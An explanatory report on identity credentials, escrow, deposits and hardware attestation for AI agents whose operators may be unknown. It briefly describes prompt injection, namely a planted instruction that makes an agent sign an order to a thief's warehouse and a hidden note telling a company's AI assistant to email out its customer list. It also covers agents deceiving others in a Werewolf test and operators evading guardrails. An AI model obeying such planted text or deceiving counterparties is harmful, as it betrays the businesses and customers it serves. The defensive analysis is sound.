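4. **The counterparty verifies it.** The box maker's software checks the signatures and the expiry date, compares the order with the limits, and asks the issuer whether the credential is still valid.
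5. **The issuer revokes it.** If somebody steals the key, the company tells the issuer, which marks the credential as cancelled. The box maker's next check then fails.

The value of the credential depends heavily on the first step. South and colleagues would accept a link to either an email account or a stronger form of digital identity. A box maker with an unpaid invoice could use a company registration number to identify whom to sue, but an email address would be of little use.

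Chan and colleagues list four conditions for trusting an ID. It must arrive unaltered, it must come from the claimed issuer, it must belong to the agent presenting it, and the counterparty must trust the issuer. Existing cryptography can largely ensure the first three, but the counterparty has to judge the issuer for itself. Even an honest issuer can pass on outdated information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's safety document, so an ID linking to that document would have described an older system.

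Revoking credentials is especially difficult with short-lived operators, because somebody has to notice that the operator has gone, and a dissolved company has no staff left to report it. The issuer can make credentials expire after, say, thirty days unless the operator renews them, but this works only if a person does the renewing. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest something like Let's Encrypt, a service that automatically issues security certificates to websites. Automation would make credentials much easier to get, but the software of an agent whose operator has gone could keep renewing its credential for years.

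### What a valid signature proves

Web Bot Auth is a method of signing web requests based on the same standard as ChatGPT agent's signatures. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) has the agent include in each request the web address where its operator publishes the public keys, so any website can find them.

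A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to resend it until the signature expires, so a careful box maker would reject repeated order numbers.

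**A signature doesn't prove good intent.** A fraudster can register a web address in minutes, publish a key there and validly sign every order. Stricter checks by an issuer would make this harder, but a properly registered company can still plan not to pay.

**A valid signature doesn't prove sound behaviour either.** If a planted instruction persuades the agent to send the boxes to a thief's warehouse, the agent signs that order with its own key, so the signature is valid. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could scan an agent's history for planted instructions and add a certificate to its ID, but that party would then see everything the agent had done.

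**Web Bot Auth also doesn't prove who is in control now.** It treats the web address, rather than the key, as the identity, so operators can replace their keys and still be recognized. But someone who buys or hijacks the address also takes over the identity. Someone who steals a key can also sign as the original operator, and the draft has no means of revoking the key. The operator can remove it from its list, but each website will accept the key until that website refreshes its saved copy of the list.

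A signature still lets the box maker tell that today's order came from the same address as last month's, and limit or block orders from an address that has caused trouble. But this works best with operators that want people to recognise them, because an agent can abandon one address and set up another.

### How the main designs differ

Signed web requests are one of several designs, which identify different things and cover different operators.

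| Design | What it identifies | Who issues it | Whom it covers | If the operator changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | A web address and its keys | Whoever controls the address | Operators that choose to sign | A new owner of the address keeps the identity |
| Verifiable credentials | Whatever the issuer vouches for, such as a company or a permission | Any organisation the counterparty trusts | Operators the issuer has accepted | The old credential works until it expires or the issuer revokes it |
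| Agent payment schemes | The agent, the buyer's authorisation or both | Payment and technology companies, and buyers who sign authorisations | Purchases through participating shops | An old authorisation works until it expires or someone cancels it |
| Customer checks | The customer paying for a model or computer | The model or computing provider | That provider's customers | The old name stays on the account until the provider checks again |
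| Public registers | A listed agent and usually its operator | The register's manager, or operators themselves | Listed agents | The entry is wrong until someone updates it |
| Proof-of-personhood credentials | One unique human, without saying who | An organisation that enrols people | People who have enrolled | The original person may lend or sell the credential |

*Verifiable credentials* are signed digital statements in a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The holder can present one directly and reveal only what is needed, so the procurement company could prove that it has insurance without handing over its accounts. South and colleagues consider them better for privacy than OpenID Connect, which routes logins through a central provider. But they warn that renewing and revoking credentials at scale needs more work, and they expect a mixture of the two to be most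 practical.

Some designs do without a central issuer. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours globally unique identifiers that agents' software generates cryptographically. No single company can control who gets one, but anyone can generate as many as they like. Such an identifier leads to an accountable party only if somebody has checked the operator and attached a credential.

Credentials are also harder to use between companies. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that when one organisation's agent contacts another organisation, the receiving organisation has to evaluate authority that depends on an issuer the sender trusts, usually without any prior agreement between the two organisations. The box maker, for example, may receive a genuine credential from an identity company it has never heard of.

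Agent payment schemes are closer to what the box maker needs because they can cover a particular purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) compares several. Google's AP2 ties each signed mandate to the contents of the transaction, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates the agent to the shop, and a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout. A mandate for 200 cake boxes at $210 is much better evidence than a general signature because it wouldn't match an order for 2,000.

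The design in *Provable Authority* is meant to keep permissions up to date. Before each purchase, it checks the organisation's current record of who may act for it, reserves the money against any spending limits, and issues a single-use credential. If the bakery chain replaces its procurement company, the old agent's next purchase should fail, provided someone at the chain has updated the record.

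*Customer checks* are common in banking, where they are called "know your customer". A model provider or cloud company could confirm its customers' identities before letting them run agents. The box maker usually wouldn't see the result, but a court could ask for it later. Cloud companies could also check people who run open models on rented machines, which model providers can't do. If a reseller buys the service, though, the provider may have verified only the reseller.

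Chan and colleagues give an example of how these checks could work with IDs. Suppose someone runs a phone scam with an agent, and the agent launches helpers on several companies' systems. The phone company records each helper's ID, which links back to the original agent. Police can then get a warrant for the companies' logs and find the user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that investigators might find the same person by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs would mostly save time.

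*Public registers* can contain checked information or only what operators claim about themselves. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a public card that lists an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The card makes an honest agent easier to recognise, but it is closer to a set of operator claims than to a checked record. A marketplace could make the listing more useful by checking each operator and removing entries that nobody has confirmed in the past year.

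*Proof-of-personhood credentials* show that an account belongs to a unique human without revealing their name. They could stop one person from presenting sixty fake suppliers as independent. South and colleagues propose combining them with delegation, so that an agent could show it is software acting for a verified human. The box maker would learn that the agent acts for a real person, but not whom to bill. The credentials also fit companies poorly, because a bakery chain isn't a person, so an employee would have to use their own credential for the chain's agent.

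### Standards and adoption in late 2026

Most of the standards are unfinished. The IETF working group on Web Bot Auth adopted Meunier and Major's text on 1 September 2026, meaning it agreed to develop the text further. The OAuth working group held online meetings that month, and more were planned for October. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group was examining whether long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. Flanagan stresses that a proposal discussed there isn't necessarily an accepted standard.

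At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth group held a joint session with a group that works on identity for running software. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the two groups discussed how OAuth has often failed to distinguish a program's identity from that of one running copy. This difference matters for agents that launch helpers. A box maker, for example, might want to block the one copy that is placing strange orders without blocking everyone else who uses the same product.

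Another session at that meeting, AUDIT, was about tracing delegation. In July, the IETF had declined an earlier request for the session, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). The November agenda allowed thirty minutes to discuss the scope and charter of a possible working group and ruled out presentations of specific solutions, so the work was at a much earlier stage than Web Bot Auth.

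*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a design in which the user's software, each agent and each outside service keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. In one example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Three companies' agents handled the request, and the linked records would show which agent departed from it. The shared identifier would also remove much of the guesswork of matching separate logs by time. The design doesn't depend on trusting the agent's own account, because services keep records too. But Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude.

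Other standards bodies are also involved. Bill Fisher of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argued for a strong identity foundation for agents in an August blog post (Fisher, 2026, *Back to the Future*). The post is a sign of official interest, but it isn't a standard. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication between the W3C and the IETF than she expected, but she names at least half a dozen other organisations working on parts of the problem. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records that the W3C's credentials group was enforcing a ban on non-human agents on its mailing list so that it could attribute every message to an individual. At the same meeting, the group watched a demonstration of a proposed identity system for agents.

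There is little good evidence on how many agents carry credentials. Arkose Labs, a security vendor, sorts well-behaved agents into those that disclose themselves, for example by signing their requests, and those that don't, but these categories don't show how common each kind is. The company also has a commercial interest in the distinction because it sells a product that judges agents by behaviour rather than identity.

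Most of the 30 agents covered by the independent 2025 AI Agent Index had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, which suggests that voluntary disclosure is patchy. This is only indirect evidence about the use of verified credentials, because a product can tell people it is an AI without providing one. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would be practical at scale.

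Low adoption makes a missing credential almost meaningless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of agents are malicious, none of them carry credentials, and only 2% of honest ones do. The chance that an agent without a credential is malicious is then

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 10.2%

which is barely higher than the 10% the box maker started with. If it refused all such agents, it would turn away nearly all its honest customers' agents. If 90% of honest agents had credentials, the chance would rise to 53%, and refusing the rest might well be sensible. But 47% of the agents it refused would still be honest.

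### Agents outside every scheme

An operator that runs an open model on its own computer can stay out of any voluntary scheme. Web Bot Auth, for example, explicitly lets operators choose whether to sign their requests. Such an operator controls the software that would sign them, so it can remove the signing code or never install it. The model's developer can't check an operator that only downloaded a file, and a cloud company can't check one that doesn't rent a machine.

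South and colleagues note that self-hosted agents can use the same kind of delegation credentials as commercial ones. But their operators choose whether to use them. An operator planning to cheat has no reason to, and an honest hobbyist may not bother.

Businesses can put pressure on operators by asking for credentials before providing a service. A phone company could require them before an agent makes calls, and a bank could require them for large transfers. Chan and colleagues recommend starting with services like these, where an agent can do serious damage. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a limit on how much they can do. The box maker could similarly give thirty days' credit only to agents with a verified operator and ask all others to pay first.

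This pressure is much weaker if an agent can pass as a human customer. An agent that operates an ordinary web browser may look like a person clicking through the order form. A website that can't tell the difference can enforce its rule for agents only by also asking people to prove that they are human.

### Privacy, anonymous speech and exclusion

Agents can reveal more about people than ordinary web browsing, because their requests often include the person's goal. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer knowing. No airline needs all of that information, but if every request carries the same identifier, companies could piece it together by comparing records.

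Identity schemes can create such records even when nobody intends to track anyone. In South and colleagues' main design, the identity provider handles each login, so it could see which services an agent uses. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that their linked audit records could reveal the size of a task and everyone who took part in it. Chan and colleagues write that advertisers could also follow a long-running agent and try to influence what it buys. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

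Requiring operators to identify themselves may also discourage people from speaking. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Someone who uses an agent to translate and post a complaint about their employer has much the same reason to stay anonymous as someone who hands out leaflets. The comparison is weaker for an operator whose thousand agents pose as a thousand citizens. A proof-of-personhood credential could address that problem by limiting each person to one account, without requiring a name. Requiring a name is much easier to justify for a purchase on credit than for a blog post.

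Some honest people would have trouble getting a credential, for example because they lack identity documents or run a small project that isn't a registered company. Chan and colleagues warn that people who run their own agents could lose access to services or have to switch to a large provider. They also worry that businesses could use information in IDs to rank users unfairly, and that someone whose ID a criminal had copied might struggle to prove their innocence. These burdens would grow with adoption, because businesses have to accept agents without credentials only until nearly everyone has one, and the few who can't get one may then be shut out.

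Identity schemes can also give a few companies a great deal of power. An issuer that cancels a firm's credential could cut that firm off from every business that requires one. South and colleagues give Google and Facebook as examples of identity providers, and both already know a lot about their users. Web Bot Auth reduces this risk somewhat, because anyone with a web address can publish keys without an issuer's approval. But the companies that filter traffic for many websites would probably still have a lot of influence over which addresses get through. Meunier works for Cloudflare, one of the largest of these companies, and Major works for Google.

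Many transactions don't require knowing who operates the agent. Flanagan points out that a business can establish that an agent has permission to do something without knowing who gave it. If an agent pays for boxes before they ship, the box maker has little reason to ask whose money it was.

### Pseudonyms that a court can lift

Supporters of identity schemes can reply that operators needn't give up their privacy to everyone they deal with. An issuer could check an operator's real name and then give the operator a different pseudonym for each counterparty. The box maker would know only that a particular issuer had verified the customer. If the customer didn't pay, a court could order the issuer to reveal the name.

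Parts of this already exist. *HTTP Signature-Key Header* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) describes several ways for software to supply the keys for its signatures, including pseudonymous keys and certificates that lead to an identified party. A pseudonymous key alone isn't enough. It lets the box maker recognise a returning customer, but a court would have no one to ask for the customer's name. Some proof-of-personhood designs deliberately have the same limitation, because even the issuer can't link a pseudonym to a person. An operator with that level of privacy therefore can't be identified through a court.

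Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifiers in audit records so that only chosen auditors can read them. They also suggest that whenever a request leaves a company, the company replace the names in the delegation chain with a meaningless code and keep the list linking codes to names. This would protect the procurement company's staff from curious suppliers. But if the procurement company cheated, it would be holding the evidence against itself, so someone independent has to hold the list for this to work.

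**The arrangement would make large claims easier to pursue.** A florist with a $40,000 loss could ask the issuer directly instead of following a trail through email, hosting and payment companies. If each step has a 90% chance of working, the six-step trail leads to a person only 53% of the time, while a single request to the issuer works 90% of the time. Even one court order costs too much for a box maker owed $210, who would need a cheaper remedy, such as a deposit that the issuer could pay out without revealing anybody's name.

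**Identifying the operator helps less when the operator disappears or changes.** A court can learn the name of a dissolved company, but the company has no money. If the operator has sold the agent, the credential's issuer may know only who registered it. The issuer should therefore check regularly who controls the agent and keep its records after the credential expires, for at least as long as a victim can sue.

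**Due process also depends on the court.** In the United States, some courts require evidence before they unmask an anonymous speaker. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required claimants to try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements they objected to and support their case with evidence. The court then weighed the claim against the right to speak anonymously. Scott Shambaugh, whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked in a blog post, could have tried to meet a test like this if the agent's operator had registered with an issuer. But an authoritarian government could order an issuer within its reach to name a dissident without any such test. Chan and colleagues warn about government overreach and about hackers stealing an issuer's list of operators.

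Splitting the list among several organisations would reduce these risks. Suppose three organisations each hold part of the information, and any two of them together can reveal a name. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of a break-in or an improper order that it obeys, the chance that at least two of them fail in the same year is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

compared with 1% for a single issuer. Legitimate requests would also become more reliable. If each organisation has a 95% chance of answering a valid court order, at least two of the three will do so 99.3% of the time. The organisations would have to be in different countries, because a government with power over all three could simply order them to cooperate. A victim might then need help from courts in two countries, which would probably be worthwhile for a serious intrusion but not for most unpaid bills.

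## Dealing with an agent whose operator stays unknown

Many agents will never carry a credential that can be traced to a person, and some of them will offer useful work. Suppose a bakery chain has 10,000 customer records full of misspelt addresses and duplicates. An agent the chain knows nothing about offers to clean them for $200. Cleaning them by hand would take staff about 167 hours and cost $5,000.

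The chain can safely accept if it can keep its own losses small whatever the agent does, because it would then have little need to pursue the operator. It can limit its losses by checking the result, holding back money, restricting what the agent can affect, and delaying any step it couldn't reverse. The dollar figures in this example are invented.

### Checking the result

Before sending anything, an employee picks 150 records at random, cleans them by hand and keeps the answers secret. This takes two and a half hours and costs $75. When the agent returns the file, the chain compares those 150 records with its own answers. If a fraction f of the returned records are wrong, a sample of n records will contain at least one error with probability

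1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of the records are wrong, the sample will contain at least one error about 95% of the time. But a chain that rejects any file with an error in the sample will also reject about 14% of files from a careful agent that gets only one record in a thousand wrong.

Sampling works against carelessness but is very weak against sabotage. If the agent has tampered with a single record, the sample has a 1.5% chance of including it. Tomašev and colleagues warn of contractors that complete a task properly but hide something in the work to exploit later. For example, the agent could add a line to one customer's notes telling the chain's own AI assistant to email out the customer list. Software can catch this by checking that every field the agent had no reason to change still matches the original. That check would miss a false delivery address, because the agent's job is to change addresses.

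If the chain can't check the work itself, it could pay an auditor or ask for a cryptographic proof that a particular program processed the file, though the proof wouldn't show that the program's corrections were right. Tomašev and colleagues also describe giving the same question to several agents and rewarding those that agree with the majority. That seems risky when the agents are strangers, since one hidden operator could be running most of them.

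### Holding the payment or a deposit

In *escrow*, a third party holds the buyer's money until the work passes an agreed test. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard way to do this for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, where a program holds the money. The cleaning job would go like this:

1. The bakery chain puts $200 into escrow.
2. The agent submits the cleaned file.
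3. An evaluator, the only party that can mark the job as completed, approves or rejects it.
4. Approval pays the agent. Rejection, or a missed deadline, entitles the chain to its money back.

As *Tempting the Agent* points out, the underlying system doesn't require anyone to link an agent to a verified real-world party, so hidden operators can use escrow. Escrow also protects them, because the chain can't keep the file and refuse to pay unless it controls the evaluator.

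*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that since nobody can sue an agent, the escrow program can serve as the court. This is convincing when a program can determine whether the work is right. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decentralised infrastructure for agents, tested such a case on a local copy of Ethereum's software. The job was to compute a document's digital fingerprint, and the evaluating program recomputed it before deciding. This used 3 to 21 times as much gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation) as an ordinary approval. In the test, the escrow also allowed an approval after the deadline if the refund hadn't gone through, so a buyer should claim its refund promptly.

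No program can recompute the correct version of 10,000 messy addresses, so an evaluator has to judge the sample. Another survey on the security of commerce between agents, *SoK* (2026), describes how a dishonest seller could bribe the evaluator, flood the pool of candidates with its own identities, or secretly run both the evaluator and the agent that does the work. The bakery chain can avoid most of this by insisting on an evaluator it can identify, even though the agent's operator stays hidden.

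Escrow gives the agent a good reason to do the work, since an untouched file would almost certainly fail the test and earn nothing. But it doesn't stop the agent from doing the work well and then selling the customer list. To deter that, the chain could require a deposit from the agent's own money. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer describes AgentBond, a design in which an agent that fails forfeits its deposit to the client. If the agent and client disagree, three reviewers compare the input, the agent's script and the output, and the majority decides.

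A deposit D deters misconduct worth g to the operator if the chain has a chance c of proving it before the deposit goes back, and

D ≥ g/c

If the list would sell for $1,000 and the chain has a 5% chance of proving where the leak came from, the deposit has to be $20,000. Few honest operators would put that up for a $200 job. Even one that had the money would lose about $100 in interest, half its fee, by locking it away for a month at an annual rate of 6%.

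### Limiting what the agent can affect

The chain would be much safer sending the agent a copy of the records to clean than giving it a login to the live database, even though a login is easiest. Before sending the copy, it could remove everything except the addresses and label each one with a random number, so that only the chain can match them to customers. When the file comes back, staff should open it on an isolated machine and load only the address fields.

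| Arrangement | Fee | Damage to live database | Leaked data | Most the chain can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance, login to live database | $200 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,200 |
| Test and escrow, login to live database | $0 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Test and escrow, full copy | $0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Test and escrow, copy of addresses only | $0 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

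These totals assume that the test catches a bad file. Escrow removes only the $200, and most of the improvement comes from restricting the data. By Coleman's rule, the chain would need to be about 94% confident that the agent would behave well in the first arrangement, but only about 30% in the last.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It considers escrow enough when the customer risks only the fee, as with a set of slides. If the customer has to hand over money before it can check the outcome, as with currency trading, the paper adds collateral from the agent and an underwriter that covers losses. Customer data is also at risk before anyone can check the result, but its loss is harder to price.

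Giving the agent a copy of the records without names and phone numbers makes it less useful. It can't tell whether two records at the same address belong to one person or to a couple, so staff have to remove the duplicates themselves.

Like spending limits, limits on data can fail across several jobs. If the chain splits the file among ten agents and one operator runs all ten, that operator has every address. The chain should therefore count everything it has sent to strangers as if one party had received it all.

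### Delaying steps that can't be reversed

The chain could use the cleaned addresses at one shop for four weeks while the others keep the old database, though it would have to run two systems during that time. If staff notice half of the remaining errors each week, they will have found about 94% of them after four weeks. The chain can easily restore the old version if it has kept a copy and a log of new orders.

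Under the bond that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a buyer that challenges the work within a set period has to match the agent's deposit. This discourages frivolous complaints, but a large deposit would also discourage a reasonable complaint about a $200 job. The payment could also be held for the same period. An error found later affects only the agent's reputation, which matters little to an operator that can change its name.

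Delay doesn't help once an action has permanent effects. Tomašev and colleagues give financial trades, deleted databases and sent emails as examples. If the chain posts 10,000 vouchers to the cleaned addresses on the first day, it can't get them back. It could post 100 first and see how many are returned undelivered. But if the customer list leaks, waiting won't make it private again.

### The same agent as a confidential adviser

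Now suppose the chain's owners are thinking of selling to a rival and ask the unidentified agent what price to accept. To give useful advice, the agent needs to see the accounts and know about the possible sale. A leak could cost the owners $500,000 by weakening their negotiating position or scaring off staff.

The owners can check the agent's arithmetic, but they may never learn whether they could have got a better price. Splitting the task into verifiable parts would leave out the judgement the owners wanted to buy. They could ask a second adviser, but that would put the secret at risk again.

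Escrow can still hold the fee, but the evaluator would have no objective test and would need to read the confidential accounts. A deposit large enough to deter a leak would be even less realistic than before, because the accounts are worth far more to a rival than a list of addresses. Giving the agent a copy protects the original accounts from damage, but the agent could still leak their contents.

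The owners can still protect themselves somewhat by waiting before acting on the advice, hiding the company's name and rounding its figures. But the more they hide, the more generic the advice becomes, and a rival would probably recognise a local chain from its size and number of shops anyway. The safest option would be to run the adviser's software on an offline computer that the owners control, but the agent's operator may refuse because this would mean giving away its software.

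### Proof of what software is running

Special hardware offers a compromise. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor designed to isolate a program from everything else on the machine, including the machine's owner. Through *remote attestation*, it can prove to someone far away which program it is running:

1. As the program loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of its code.
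2. When the program produces an answer, the hardware signs a statement containing that fingerprint and one of the question and answer.
3. The user checks the signature and compares the code's fingerprint with that of a published program.

The user doesn't need to learn the operator's name. The proof also covers a problem that identity checks miss. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model. The bakery's owners could insist on a published program that cannot store their accounts or send them elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues recommend checking the software this way before giving it sensitive data.

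*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests attestation with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. The system proves that an answer passed through a particular *guardrail*, a program that screens what an agent receives and produces, while keeping the rest of the agent private. Verification caught all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 altered proofs and all 100 altered answers. Responses took about 34% longer on average. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that could run the agent.

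The proof was much more reliable than the harmful-content guardrail, which caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the same experiments. The guardrail's code has to be public for the proof to work, so a dishonest operator can practise getting around it. Jin and colleagues warn against treating the proof as evidence of safety, since an agent could pass every check and still give misleading financial advice.

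An attested program may also depend on something outside the protected hardware. The agents in this trial sent every model request to an outside company, so the bakery's accounts would have left the protected machine. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes proof that certain code is running from proof that a certain model produced an output, and describes a separate method for the second. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes also attesting that an agent's actions stay within its authorised job. The owners could not use any of these proofs to judge whether $4 million is a good price.

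When the operator is hidden, the most serious gap in attestation is physical security. Attestation shows what is running but not where, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud*. They cite attacks costing under $1,000 in which someone with access to the machine tampers with its hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that on some processors the attacker can extract the signing key and forge attestations. An unknown operator who keeps the machine on their own premises could do this.

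Rezabek and colleagues address this by combining the processor's proof with a cloud company's proof that the machine is in the company's data centre. They built a version on Google's cloud. *TEE Anchor* similarly relies on an endorsement from a known organisation. The bakery's owners would then have to know who controls the machine, but not who is renting it.

### Trials in real markets

Escrow for agents has been used a lot, but there is little evidence about how well it prevents losses. Virtuals Protocol, the company whose system led to ERC-8183, reported 1.77 million completed jobs by February 2026, according to the podcast site Own Your Mind. That figure suggests the payment process works at scale, but it doesn't show how often evaluators were wrong or how many of the buyers and sellers were independent. According to the same page, ERC-8183 has no appeal against a bad evaluator, and judging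 subjective work took considerable refinement.

Another developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion reported testing an evaluator that used three AI models. Two approved the work and one rated the evidence insufficient, so the system rejected the work. A test on a single job can show that the software runs, but it is too small to show whether the software makes good decisions.

Stronger checks have barely reached the market. ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for registering agents, includes a registry for independent checks of their work. These checks could use deposits or trusted hardware. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no live deployment of that registry on the three blockchains it studied up to 13 May 2026, although more than 170,000 agents had registered. Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a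 working service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study with a similar finding. Evidence on whether deposits reduce fraud among real agents is still lacking.

### A narrow agent or shared standards

The bakery chain may also want its own agent to deal with strangers. Reid and colleagues describe two options, which lead to opposite designs, for an organisation that decides to operate in open environments.

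The first option is to limit the agent so tightly that it can't do much harm. Reid and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that offers standard answers or helps people choose from a catalogue. The organisation gives it few tools, narrow goals and fixed formats for anything it passes on, then has testers pose as hostile counterparties. The bakery's agent might only be able to post cleaning jobs from a template, with a total budget of $200 and no access to customer records. A stranger who manipulated it completely could get no more than $200, but the agent also couldn't arrange an unusual job or negotiate a better deal.

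The second option is a general-purpose agent that relies on voluntary shared standards. Reid and colleagues call this *polycentric governance*, in which several independent authorities operate in the same area. The agent has to connect to trusted services, such as identity registries, find other agents that follow the same standards, and verify that they do. It could then do a much wider range of work.

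Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted organisation issuing the credentials. They also found no working reputation system that met their requirements for resisting fake identities and overly positive reviews. A general agent would therefore have broad powers before most of its protection is available. Until that changes, the narrow design seems the better choice for most businesses, especially since they can adopt it without waiting for anyone else.

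### Treating every stranger as untrusted

With either design, Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. Good behaviour is weak evidence because a dishonest agent can fake it for as long as it needs to. They cite a test based on the game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a liar among them. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. This is decent evidence that agents are poor at spotting liars, but it doesn't show how many liars they will meet.

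To follow the advice, an organisation writes down which unknown parties its agents may deal with, how much the agents may risk, what they must verify and when they should withdraw. The same caution applies to whatever an outside tool returns.

The main objection is that this shuts out honest newcomers and loses useful cooperation. A student with an excellent data-cleaning agent may be unable to afford a deposit or wait four weeks for payment. Hua and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which an underwriter overestimates the risk and good providers have to put up collateral unnecessarily.

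Their simulation of 5,000 jobs illustrates the trade-off. Customers paid before they could check the result, and 15% of jobs failed on average. Hua and colleagues assumed that 90% of providers would post a very small deposit but only 10% would post one equal to the full amount at stake. When the underwriter judged risk perfectly and added no margin to its price, 45% of customers chose cover and customers' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost money. At double the price, 13% chose cover and losses fell by 24%.

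The loss figures overstate the benefit because they leave out what customers paid for cover. None of the reported measures includes the good jobs that never took place because a provider refused to post a deposit, and the objection is about those lost jobs. Hua and colleagues didn't calibrate the model to real markets, so it illustrates the trade-off without measuring it.

An untrusted newcomer can still be given work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving unproven agents strict spending caps and more oversight, then loosening these as they build a record. But a patient cheat can complete ten small jobs honestly to get access to a large one. The bakery chain can avoid depending on the record by basing its caps on what it could bear to lose. It could then offer the address job to the student on the same terms as anyone else, and wouldn't show its accounts to a stranger even after a hundred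 good jobs.
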